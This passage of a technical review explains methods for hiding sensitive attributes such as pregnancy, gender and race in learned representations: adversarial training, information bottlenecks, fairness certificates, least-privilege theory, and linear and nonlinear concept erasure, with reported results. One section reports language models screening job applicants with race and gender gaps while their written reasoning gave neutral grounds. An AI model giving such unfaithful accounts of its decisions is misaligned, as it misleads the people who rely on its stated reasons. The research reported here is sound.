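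Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Using five adversaries at once brought the new classifier down to 54.8%, and with ten the network could no longer learn sentiment. Elazar and Goldberg also made one dialect more common among positive tweets. This is closer to the shop's situation, because dialect then helps predict sentiment. In that setting, a probe reached 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with one.

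The gap arises because training changes the encoder only enough to defeat the current adversary. It may move the information to a part of E that the adversary is not using, where a new classifier can find it. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), a plain logistic regression still recovered attributes from representations after adversarial training. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) addresses the case in which the task and the attribute overlap heavily, by splitting the representation into a part to share and a part to keep private. Its results are roughly equal to those of earlier methods.

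The most thorough recent comparison concerns face verification, in which a system stores a representation of each enrolled person and compares it with a new photograph. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested their own method and ten earlier ones for removing gender and ethnicity from such representations. They measured leakage by training classifiers afterwards and using the accuracy of the strongest, averaged over the groups so that guessing scores 50% for gender. Training new classifiers mattered because the adversary used during training could understate leakage. In one variant of their method, the adversary never exceeded 51.8%, while a later classifier reached at least 62.2%.

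The finished method lowers the accuracy of gender prediction from 96.0% to 52.5% or less. Most of its advantage comes from starting with a compressed representation that already tells people apart, and from a penalty that keeps two photographs of the same person similar. But at a setting that accepts one impostor in a thousand, the system recognised only 82.4% of genuine matches, down from 97.6%, so it would turn away a legitimate user more than one time in six. The best earlier method recognised 76.7%. Several earlier methods could not get gender accuracy below 70% at any setting.

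At one setting, the attackers' accuracy at predicting ethnicity rose from 36.2% to 53.4% when they trained on faces closer to those in the test. Guessing among the four groups would score 25%. Removing all information about gender and ethnicity is impossible, because a representation that identifies a person exactly also determines both.

### Keeping only what the task needs

An information bottleneck can do without an adversary. It relies on mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Training maximises

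I(E; W) − β · I(E; X)

The first term favors information that helps predict the task's answer. The second imposes a penalty of β for every bit about the purchase history that E retains. If a member's choice of shampoo does not help forecast next week's purchases, keeping it adds to the penalty without improving the forecast, so training should remove it from E.

This should work well against attributes that have nothing to do with the task. But pregnancy helps to forecast nappy purchases, so a bottleneck will keep it along with everything else useful for the forecast. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), which itself proposes a compression method, concedes that a useful representation may still reveal an attribute correlated with the task or with the features the task needs.

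Engineers can add a third term, −λ · I(E; Z), which separately penalizes information about a named attribute. This is the version in Song and Shmatikov's table. Mutual information between long lists of numbers is hard to compute, so training uses approximations, which can fail. When Song and Shmatikov raised λ on three of their datasets, the models stopped learning their main task, while the probe did as well as before. They attribute this to a reconstruction term in the approximation, which outweighed the other terms and kept information about the input in E.

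A low probe score can also mean that the representation has lost nearly all its information. Öztürk and colleagues tested a privacy funnel, which is related to the bottleneck and limits information about a chosen attribute. At the strongest setting, gender prediction was close to chance, but the average similarity between two representations was 0.995 (out of 1) whether they came from the same person or from different people. The system recognised fewer than 0.1% of genuine matches. At a milder setting, gender prediction was also close to chance, and the system recognised 8.2% of genuine matches.

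### Certificates

Neither method rules out a better probe. Researchers in fair representation learning have looked for a certificate, which is a proven limit on what any later classifier can do with E. It usually limits the disparity between groups. If a classifier built on E outputs "yes" for 60% of pregnant members and 20% of the others, its disparity is 0.4. The limit applies to every classifier built on E, including one that somebody builds to detect pregnancy.

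The difficulty is that nobody can check every classifier on a space of 128 numbers. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, avoid it by allowing E only a small set of values. A decision tree sorts people into cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. Suppose that the shop's tree has three cells:

| Cell | Share of pregnant members | Share of other members |
|---|---|---|
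| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 40% |

The best possible detector predicts "pregnant" in every cell where the first share is larger, which here is only cell 1. It correctly classifies 60% of pregnant members and 80% of the others, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 70%. The largest disparity any classifier can produce is therefore 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 0.4. The shares are estimated from a sample, so Jovanović and colleagues replace them with upper confidence limits and get a certificate that holds with 95% confidence.

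In one test on health records, with age as the protected attribute, a classifier trained on these representations had a disparity of 26.2%, and the certificate was 39.1%. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 more classifiers, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had disparities below the certificate. A certificate of 39.1% guarantees that nobody can detect the age group from E with a balanced accuracy above about 70%, which still leaves room to infer age better than chance. The certificates were looser when the researchers reused the representations for new tasks, ranging from 0.48 to 0.73 when the measured disparities were at most 0.20. On the income data, restricting E to cells lowered the best achievable accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

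*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose the limit in advance. Its method holds out part of the data, trains an encoder on the rest, and then trains a separate adversary to recover Z. A statistical test on the held-out data checks whether the largest disparity is below the user's limit with, say, 90% confidence. If the test fails, the method reports no solution. Over 20 training runs on each of three datasets, the method stayed within the limit at least 90% of the time. Most of the six older methods tested often exceeded the limit, although they had satisfied it on validation data.

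The proof assumes the best possible adversary, but in practice the researchers trained a network as well as they could. Using a fresh adversary avoids the error that Elazar and Goldberg found, but a better one could still break the guarantee. FARE's cell-based certificate does not depend on this assumption. Both kinds of certificate hold only for people drawn from the same population as the data.

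### What the permitted answer reveals

All of these methods penalise any trace of Z in E, including traces that the shop cannot avoid if it is to do its authorised task. To see how much that is, let W be whether a member will buy nappies next month, and take 1,000 members:

| | Pregnant | Not pregnant |
|---|---|---|
| Buys nappies | 40 | 20 |
| Does not buy nappies | 10 | 930 |

Someone who knows nothing about a member should guess "not pregnant" and will be right 950 times. Someone who knows W should guess "pregnant" for the 60 buyers and "not pregnant" for the rest, and will be right 40 + 930 = 970 times. The increase from 950 to 970 comes from permitted inference. Anyone allowed to know the answer to the task can make this inference, and no change to the representation will prevent it. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues call this fundamental leakage in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege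 Learning* (2024).

A permitted inference can be harmful. Among the 60 buyers, the probability of pregnancy rises from 5% to 67%, but overall accuracy changes only modestly, which hides this rise. Stadler and colleagues found that labelling faces as "attractive" reveals something about gender, because the two labels are correlated in their data. They suggest that providers test whether the permitted answer reveals especially sensitive attributes and tell people the result.

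Computer security has a principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. A program should have only the access it needs to do its job. *No More, No Less* (2026) carries the idea over to language models. For representations, Stadler and colleagues define it as a limit on what E adds to the permitted inference. A representation satisfies the principle with parameter γ if, for every attribute Z,

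P(correct guess of Z from E and W) / P(correct guess of Z from W) ≤ 2^γ

Suppose the shop's representation and W together allow 985 correct guesses about pregnancy. The ratio is 985/970, and its base-2 logarithm is 0.022, so γ must be at least 0.022. If γ were 0, E would add nothing to the answer. What E does add is called the conditional leakage, which researchers also measure after erasing a concept from a finished model.

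Stadler and colleagues explicitly connect their definition to purpose limitation. The definition suits that rule better than requiring E to reveal nothing, since an organisation allowed to carry out a task is presumably allowed to know its result. But a representation could fully satisfy the definition and still leave marketing with a list of 60 people, 40 of whom are pregnant.

### The least-privilege theorem

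Stadler and colleagues measure a representation's utility in the same units. They divide the accuracy of predicting W from E by the accuracy of guessing W without E, then take the base-2 logarithm. If the shop predicts nappy purchases correctly for 970 members using E, and for 940 by always guessing "no", the utility is log₂(970/940), or 0.045.

The theorem applies to tasks in which every answer has a probability above zero for every input, here a purchase history. For such tasks, a representation that satisfies least privilege with parameter γ cannot have a utility above γ. The shop's representation has a utility of 0.045, so at least one attribute must gain 0.045 or more. That attribute need not be pregnancy, which gained 0.022.

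An example shows where the leak comes from. There are four equally common purchase histories, A to D. Members with history A or B buy nappies nine times in ten, and members with C or D one time in ten. The encoder outputs a single bit, "high" for A and B and "low" for C and D. This raises accuracy on W from 50% to 90%, a utility of log₂ 1.8 = 0.85.

The gain is small for the obvious attribute, a member's history, because W alone allows a correct guess 45% of the time and the bit raises this to 50%. The gain is much larger for a stranger attribute, a numbered ticket assigned according to history. Among members who buy nappies, those with history A get a random ticket from 1 to 9, those with B get a random ticket from 10 to 18, everyone with C gets ticket 19, and everyone with D gets ticket 20. Among members who don't buy nappies, A and B swap roles with C and D. All 20 tickets are equally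 common in both groups, so W alone allows a correct guess 5% of the time. For a buyer, 18 tickets remain possible if the bit is "high" and only two if it is "low". The average chance of a correct guess is therefore 0.9 × 1/18 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 10%. This is double the chance from W alone, so the gain is 1, which exceeds the utility.

The example works because W never rules out any of the four histories, so the bit always adds information. The most revealing attribute in Stadler and colleagues' analysis is similar, splitting common inputs into random pieces until all the pieces are equally rare. The theorem does not depend on the architecture or the training method. Stadler and colleagues also show that least privilege faces the same limit on utility as local differential privacy, although one might hope it would sacrifice less. Local differential privacy is a stronger protection that implies least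 privilege. It adds so much noise to each person's record that any output is almost equally likely for everyone.

To see whether ordinary attributes leak too, they used 13,143 photographs of faces and 12 attributes, such as smiling, an oval face and heavy make-up. They trained a network to recognise one attribute, then had an adversary with access to a fifth of the photographs infer another attribute from the network's last layer. They did this for each pair of attributes and compared the adversary with one who knew only the task's answer. For every task, the adversary's gain on at least one other attribute exceeded the task's utility. For instance, a network trained to recognise smiles helped the adversary infer whether a person was white.

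Stadler and colleagues then used gradient reversal to censor the attribute that had leaked most in each network. Its leakage fell, but the leakage of another attribute rose, and the leakage of at least one attribute still exceeded the network's utility. They call this a whack-a-mole effect. They also found violations in hospital records and with a different method of censoring. But their benchmark is relative, so a small leak is enough to exceed the utility of a network that predicts its own task only slightly better than guessing.

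Censoring one attribute can also reduce leakage of others. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) examines traces of cameras and image processing in the representations of vision models. The researchers trained a linear layer against an adversary that predicted how an image had been compressed. The layer reduced the traces of compression and also made other types of metadata harder to read, perhaps because the encoder represents these types and compression similarly.

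### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem fails when the answer is a fixed function of the input. If members with history A or B always bought nappies and members with C or D never did, the encoder's bit would equal W, so it would be perfectly useful and reveal nothing beyond the permitted inference. The CNIL's case of crowded trains is close to this, because the number of passengers visible in a photograph depends almost entirely on the photograph. A camera could count them and send only the count.

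Forecasts are different, because a purchase history doesn't determine what a member will buy next month. The shop could get around this by defining its authorised answer as the model's forecast, which is a fixed function of the history, rather than the purchase. A system that passed on only the forecast would then satisfy least privilege with γ = 0, because leakage is measured against the purpose as the shop defines it. But this would not protect pregnant members any better, because everything the forecast reveals about them would now count as permitted.

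Between these cases lie tasks in which some answers are certain and others are not. Stadler and colleagues leave them open.

The theorem also covers every conceivable attribute, so the one that leaks may be as artificial as the tickets, and no law protects people against someone guessing a random number. A shop that only wants to keep the GDPR's special categories, such as health and ethnic origin, out of its representations needs a much weaker guarantee than the one the theorem rules out. Purpose limitation covers more than those categories, but it still concerns only uses that somebody might want to make. Stadler and colleagues mention a narrower definition that would count only attributes an attacker could identify efficiently, but it would need different mathematics and they don't attempt it. The face experiment is better evidence of a practical problem than the theorem is, because race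 and gender are legally protected.

### Hiding one named attribute

If the shop cares only about pregnancy, a separate trade-off applies, which Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, proved for one fixed attribute. An attacker's advantage, A, is the difference between how often it says "pregnant" about pregnant members and how often it says so about the others, taking the best possible attacker. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much the task's answers differ between the two groups. If A is no larger than D, then

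error rate for pregnant members + error rate for others ≥ ½ (√D − √A)²

Here the errors are wrong predictions of W. In the table of 1,000 members, 80% of the pregnant members and about 2% of the others buy nappies, so D ≈ 0.54. If the representation reveals nothing about pregnancy, A is 0 and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.27.

The actual loss of accuracy in this example is greater. With A = 0, any model built on E predicts a nappy purchase equally often in both groups, although the real rates differ by 78 percentage points. The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least 0.78, however the shop sets the model. A model that predicts few purchases misses most of the pregnant buyers, and one that predicts many is wrong about most of the other customers.

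The trade-off disappears when the attribute is unrelated to the task, because D is then 0. This was true of Elazar and Goldberg's balanced tweets, so the leak they found came from the training method, not the trade-off. A better method might in principle remove that leak without reducing performance on the task, but no method can do so when the attribute is related to the task, as with pregnancy and nappies.

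Zhao and colleagues compared nine methods on census records and photographs of faces. None both hid the attribute well and kept the task fully accurate. Adversarial methods gave the best compromise, and gradient reversal was among the more stable. Two methods based on differential privacy lost much more accuracy. The researchers also derived a minimum error for any attacker from the uncertainty about Z given E. This minimum is cautious, since it is only 19% for an attribute that divides people into two equal groups and about which E contains no information, when an attacker would actually be wrong 50% of the time. But they estimated the uncertainty from the loss of the best adversary they had trained. A stronger adversary would have a lower loss, so the minimums they report could be too high.

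The shop may be able to tolerate the loss of accuracy because, as with averaging pregnancy out, identical forecasts for all members can still add up to the right stock order as long as the mix of members stays the same.

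## Erasing a concept from a finished representation

Adversaries and bottlenecks are applied while a model trains. Many organisations start from a model that somebody else trained, or one that they can't afford to retrain. They can use linear concept erasure, which is applied after training. The shop leaves its encoder unchanged and collects the representations E of some members whose pregnancy status it knows. It uses these to compute a formula r, and from then on it passes every representation through r before anyone reads it.

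### From many projections to one

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) describes iterative null-space projection, a method built on linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each number in E by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Its weights define a direction, and two members who differ only at right angles to that direction get the same score. Subtracting from every E its component along the direction leaves a vector in the probe's null space, the set of vectors with a score of zero, so the probe can no longer distinguish between members. A second probe, trained on what remains, often finds another direction that partly predicts Z, so the method removes that one too. It continues until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common answer.

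One test of concept erasure used word embeddings for thousands of words with strong male or female associations. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds of erasure. A small neural network could still separate them with 85.0% accuracy.

Each round also deletes any other information along the removed direction. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) computed the average representation of each group and removed the direction that joins the two averages. This single projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds had, and it disturbed the rest of the space less. A probe's direction usually differs from the line between the averages, so removing the probe's direction leaves part of the difference between the groups for the next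 probe to detect.

### Why equal averages are enough

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that whether a linear predictor can recover a concept Z from a representation depends only on the representation's average for each value of Z. A representation has linear guardedness for Z if no linear predictor of Z has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss. A loss is convex, as squared error is, if the loss at an average prediction never exceeds the average of the separate losses.

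Let p be the share of pregnant members, μ₁ their average representation, μ₀ that of the other members and μ that of everyone. The theorem states that E linearly guards Z exactly when μ₁ = μ₀, which is the same as Cov(E, Z) = 0. The second half follows from the definition of covariance:

Cov(E, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Both groups have members, so p(1 − p) isn't zero, and the covariance vanishes only if the averages are equal.

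If μ₁ and μ₀ are equal, any linear predictor has the same average prediction for both groups, because its average is its value at μ₁ for pregnant members and its value at μ₀ for the others. Since the loss is convex, replacing every member's prediction with that average can't raise the average loss within either group. A constant guess therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor.

For the converse, suppose that the averages differ by d = μ₁ − μ₀. Under squared error the best constant guess is p. Tilt it slightly towards pregnant members by guessing p + t · d·(E − μ), where t is a small positive number. The expected squared error becomes

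p(1 − p) − 2t · p(1 − p)|d|² + t² · Var(d·E)

When t is small enough, the second term outweighs the third, so the tilted guess beats the constant and E doesn't guard Z. (Belrose and colleagues argue from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, but squared error needs less algebra.)

If the shop's forecaster g is linear, guardedness also requires g's average forecast to be the same for pregnant members as for everyone else.

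### The LEACE map

Plenty of formulas make the averages equal. Replacing every representation with zeros would do it. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear formula (with a constant shift) that does it with the smallest average squared change to E. It first subtracts the overall average and whitens the data, which means rotating and rescaling them until every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. It then removes the component along the line between the whitened group averages. Finally it undoes the whitening and restores the overall average. With Σ for the covariance matrix of E, the whole map is

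r(E) = E − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (E − μ)

where P keeps only the component along that one line.

For example, whitening changes nothing in a two-number representation whose covariance matrix is already the identity. If the group averages differ by (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1, then a member at (1, 0), measured from the overall average, has a component of 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6 along that vector. LEACE subtracts 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48), which moves the member to (0.64, −0.48).

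If the signal for the authorised task lies along the first axis, it moves the same way. The new vector has length √(0.64² + 0.48²) = 0.8, so the task keeps 80% of its signal. An old forecaster that uses only the first number gets 64%, and has to be retrained to use the rest.

In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) measure this kind of damage as the relative drop in a probe's ability to recover one concept after LEACE erases another. With a squared-error probe, recoverability here depends on the square of the signal's length, so the drop is 1 − 0.8² = 36%.

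To see why LEACE changes E least, let ẑ be the best linear prediction of Z from E. The error Z − ẑ is uncorrelated with every linear function of E, since otherwise a better linear prediction would exist. A linear function of E is therefore uncorrelated with Z exactly when it is uncorrelated with ẑ. Each new coordinate must meet this condition while staying as close as possible to the old one. LEACE achieves this by regressing each old coordinate on ẑ and subtracting the part that depends on ẑ. Since each new coordinate is already as close as it can be, weighting some coordinates more than others wouldn't change the answer.

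Belrose and colleagues give an example in which whitening matters. The first number in E is +1 or −1 at random, independently of Z. The second is the first plus Z, with Z also coded as +1 or −1. Deleting the second number erases Z and changes E by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces the second number with a copy of the first, which also erases Z but halves the change to 1.

They also applied LEACE to biographies represented by BERT, an early language model, to remove gender before a classifier predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. The theorem allows this because it guarantees that women's and men's representations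 have the same average across the whole population, but not within each profession.

### Preserving the task

LEACE takes no account of W, so it will damage the task whenever the task's signal overlaps with the attribute's. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition. Their method, SPLINCE, must reduce the covariance with Z to zero and leave the covariance with W exactly as it was:

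Cov(r(E), Z) = 0 and Cov(r(E), W) = Cov(E, W)

Among the linear maps that satisfy both, it picks the one that changes E least.

In the two-number example, SPLINCE sends (x, y) to (x − 0.75y, 0), which leaves the task vector (1, 0) unchanged and sends the group difference (0.6, 0.8) to zero. The average squared change rises from 1 under LEACE to 1.56. It would rise to about 10 if the cosine of the angle between the two directions were 0.95 instead of 0.6, and no such map would exist if the directions coincided. The directions for pregnancy and nappy purchases may well be close to coinciding.

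This apparent gain for the task disappears if the shop retrains its forecaster. After LEACE, all that remains of a member is a position along one line, 0.8x − 0.6y. After SPLINCE it is x − 0.75y, which is always 1.25 times as large. A linear model trained on the second number can divide its weight by 1.25 and make the same forecasts as a model trained on the first. Holstege and colleagues prove that any two projections that delete the same directions keep the same linear information, so retraining a linear model leads to identical predictions, provided that the loss has a single best solution and training doesn't penalise large weights. With such a penalty, known as regularisation, the predictions differ because SPLINCE's larger signal needs a smaller weight and so is penalised less.

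Experiments by Holstege and colleagues support this. They selected biographies so that 90% of the professors were men and 90% of the others were women. LEACE preserved only 7% of the squared covariance between the representation and the label "professor", whereas SPLINCE preserved all of it. SPLINCE gave better accuracy than LEACE with ordinary regularisation, but with very little regularisation the difference was indistinguishable from zero. On the full set of 28 professions, where the link with gender is weaker, the two methods were within 0.1 points of each other even without retraining.

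SPLINCE is more useful for a language model, whose last layer usually takes too much compute to retrain. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models sentences about people in various jobs and measured the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word. They wanted to remove stereotypes (plumbers are men) but keep facts about words (a waitress is a woman). In Llama 2 7B, one unit on the stereotype scale multiplied the odds by 3.6 before erasure and by about 0.8 after either LEACE or SPLINCE, close to the neutral value of 1. One unit on the factual scale multiplied the odds by 15.7 before erasure, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE. SPLINCE therefore amplified the factual signal well beyond its original strength, because preserving the signal's covariance with the representation does not preserve the model's behaviour.

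### Erasing inside a language model

An engineer can also insert the eraser between a model's layers, instead of after the encoder, and let the remaining layers process the altered numbers. If the output hardly changes, the model probably wasn't relying on the erased information at that point in the network.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used null-space projection to erase grammatical properties from BERT's final representations, then measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The result was clearest for phrase boundaries. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, but BERT did not use this information at that layer, since word prediction was 94.0% before it was erased and 94.2% after.

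For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), accuracy fell from 94.1% to 61.9%, against 89.7% for the control. This drop shows heavy reliance on parts of speech only if the eraser removes its target and little else, and the method had removed 264 directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, also lists this assumption. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with better erasers. The table gives word-prediction accuracy, which started at 94.1%, with the random control in brackets.

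| Property erased | Directions, null-space projection | Accuracy | Directions, LEACE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 240 | 73.0% (90.2%) | 12 | 90.2% (94.0%) |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 765 | 14.6% (4.9%) | 45 | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Grammatical role, 41 types | 779 | 8.7% (4.7%) | 41 | 86.8% (93.7%) |

In the last two rows, null-space projection did less damage than random deletion, so the experiment is no evidence about grammar. With LEACE, the random control does almost no damage, and the remaining drop is far smaller and much easier to attribute to the property. An auditor who had used only null-space projection would have greatly overestimated how much BERT depends on parts of speech.

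### Whether later layers rebuild the concept

After a concept is erased from one layer's representation, later layers still receive everything correlated with the concept and can combine those inputs nonlinearly. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained new probes on the layers after the erased one. When they erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, the later probes lost only 6 to 13 points compared with an untouched model. After erasure in the upper layers, they lost 17 to 46 points.

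Later layers recovered much less when BERT had to guess a hidden word from its context. After the part of speech was erased at the second layer, later probes scored 33% to 42%, not far above the 32% from always guessing the most common type. The likely explanation is that when a word is visible, a later layer can work out its part of speech again, because a word like "table" is usually a noun. A purchase history is like a visible word, since the network receives all of it, including the proxies. The shop should therefore expect later layers to recover what was erased at one early layer.

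Belrose and colleagues erase the concept at every layer, a method they call concept scrubbing. They fit the erasers in order, because each erasure changes what later layers receive, and erasers fitted all at once to the original model may fail. They erase the concept at the first layer, run the altered representations through to the second, fit a new eraser there, and so on to the end. If a layer rebuilds the concept, the next eraser removes whatever part of it a linear classifier could use. At some layers the LEACE maps made the representations grow until the calculation failed, so Belrose and colleagues had to blend in a second projection that never lengthens a vector.

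Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An earlier eraser that also guarantees guardedness, but doesn't adjust for correlations, raised the loss to 3.24. Scrubbing made three of the four models in another family, Pythia, predict text worse than a table of word frequencies would. Scrubbing a concept harms tasks that depend on it, and predicting text evidently depends on parts of speech.

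Later tests have tried narrower concepts. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained a small network to translate English sentences into Japanese or into logical formulas. They isolated a part of it that handled one unfamiliar sentence structure with over 90% accuracy. Erasing phrase boundaries cut that part's accuracy to almost zero in both tasks. Erasing grammatical relations did the same for the formulas but not for Japanese, so the network evidently had another way to translate. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied LEACE to three concepts at each of BERT's 12 layers and checked whether each erasure affected the tasks it should and no others. Eight of 11 checks passed. Erasing negation at the sixth layer lowered accuracy on an inference task from 59% to 45.7%, but erasing it at some other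 layers improved the results.

In the test closest to purpose limitation, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to decide which job applicants to interview (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*). When the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% between races or genders, in favour of Black and female applicants, despite instructions not to discriminate. The models' written reasoning gave neutral grounds for these decisions.

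Karvonen and Marks then edited open-weight models at each layer. They took the difference between the average activations for two groups, rescaled it, and set every applicant's position along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps fell below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. This also worked on anonymised CVs where the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of the historically Black Morehouse College. The researchers had found the race direction in a separate set of artificial examples, so the edit's success here suggests that the models were inferring race from the college, not just responding to other things it signals, such as prestige. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two of the model families and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3.

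This is the hard case, because the input contains a proxy instead of the attribute itself, and erasure still largely removed the attribute's effect on decisions. However, the edit is simpler than LEACE and has no proof of guardedness. Karvonen and Marks measured the models' decisions, so their result is evidence about whether the models used race, but it doesn't establish that a probe would fail to find race in the edited activations.

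Belrose and colleagues left open whether a network trained under such constraints would learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly instead. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) offers some reassurance. LEACE reliably made features harder, though not impossible, for networks to learn, but more complex quadratic erasers backfired.

### What the guarantee covers

LEACE's proof covers only linear predictors and their average loss. It doesn't cover the small neural network that recovered gender 85% of the time, or marketing's practice of ranking members by a score. Suppose nine of ten pregnant members score 1, the tenth scores −9, and everyone else scores 0. Both groups average 0, as guardedness requires, but nine of the ten pregnant members are at the top of the list, and the score's AUROC is 0.9.

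The proof also holds exactly only for the data the shop used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) points out that a linear probe trained to its optimum on those same data gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 by construction. An auditor who reports that figure has only confirmed the arithmetic, and needs to test on members whose data were not used to fit the eraser.

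For new members, how well the erasure works depends on how accurately the shop has estimated the group averages. Suppose that representations have 128 numbers with identity covariance, and that the true averages differ by a vector of length 1. An average over 50 pregnant members will miss the true one by about √(128/50) = 1.6, which is more than the difference the shop is trying to remove. The eraser then deletes mostly noise, and about 85% of the original difference survives. With 5,000 pregnant members in the fitting data, about 16% survives.

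## What erasure leaves behind

LEACE gives pregnant members the same average representation as everyone else, which is enough to prevent a linear probe from telling the two groups apart. A small neural network can use any other difference between the groups, such as how widely their representations spread or which numbers tend to be high together. To prevent such a network from telling them apart, an eraser has to make the whole distribution of representations the same in both groups, which makes E and Z statistically independent.

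### Matching whole distributions

Several methods rely on kernels. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two representations are, from 1 if they are identical to almost 0 if they are far apart. If the representations reveal nothing about pregnancy, two members with similar representations will share the same pregnancy status no more often than any other two members. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how far the data depart from this. Let K contain the similarity of every pair among n representations, let L contain the similarity of their Z labels, and let H be the matrix that subtracts averages. Then

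HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, the HSIC is zero only if E and Z are independent. LEACE would leave unchanged the earlier score that is 1 for nine of ten pregnant members, −9 for the tenth and 0 for everyone else. Anyone who knows a member's score can tell whether that member is pregnant, so the HSIC is positive.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, lower HSIC by alternating between two steps. First, they train a small network to reduce the HSIC between its output and Z while keeping it high between its output and the original representation (and W, if they have labels for it). Then they look for functions of that output that closely follow the original representation and the task but have no covariance with Z. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.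 Older kernel methods erased Z linearly in a kernel's feature space, which stops only readers that are linear in that space.

One of Akbari and colleagues' failed attempts is a useful warning for auditors. When they used a single, deeper network instead of many rounds, neural-network probes recovered the attribute no better than chance, but a support vector machine, another type of classifier, was right about 80% of the time. After they compressed the representation, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The information had been there before compression, in a form that was hard for the networks to learn. They therefore report the best of ten probes.

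*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) uses a linear eraser called LEOPARD, which projects every representation onto a subspace where the two groups' distributions are as similar as possible. To compare the distributions, LEOPARD uses a kernel to map the representations to a much larger set of features, then measures the distance between the two groups' averages there. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of Z but also more of everything else. LEOPARD works better after LEACE has removed the linear information about Z.

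The newest of these methods, from October, uses an autoencoder. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder e to produce the erased representation, and a decoder d to rebuild the original from the erased representation and the true value of Z. Training minimises

‖E − d(e(E), Z)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(E), Z)

The decoder receives Z as an input, so the encoder doesn't need to store it, but it must store everything else. If the reconstruction is perfect and the independence exact, the erased representation provably keeps as much information about E as any representation independent of Z can. Real training only approximates these conditions. The decoder can also steer representations. Given the erased representation of a woman's biography and the value of Z for men, it produces the representation the biography might have had if it were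 about a man.

The proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of Z, but nappy purchases are not independent of pregnancy. In a simulation by Simai and colleagues, small departures from this assumption did only a little harm.

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) trains a neural probe for Z and computes, for each representation, the direction in which a change would most affect the probe's prediction. It removes part of the representation along that direction, but only to the extent that the nearest real representations also vary that way, and it limits each step to a fraction of the distance to those neighbours. The reasoning is that real representations occupy a small part of the space, and that moving outside it damages other concepts. It trains a new probe every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and reduces differences in covariance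 between the groups.

### Gender and profession

Researchers have tried all these methods on Bias in Bios, the biographies from which LEACE removed gender. The table shows how accurately classifiers could predict gender and profession from BERT's representations after erasure. FaRM and KRaM are older nonlinear methods.

| Eraser | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
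| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 of 768 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |
| Always guessing the most common answer | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Saillenfest and Lemberger measured the first four rows and the guessing rates, and Simai and colleagues measured the two Obliviator rows and the autoencoder. The two teams used different probes, so small differences between their results mean little. The autoencoder beat Obliviator by 13 points without profession labels, though that figure comes from a single comparison. The autoencoder also did better on representations from three other language models.

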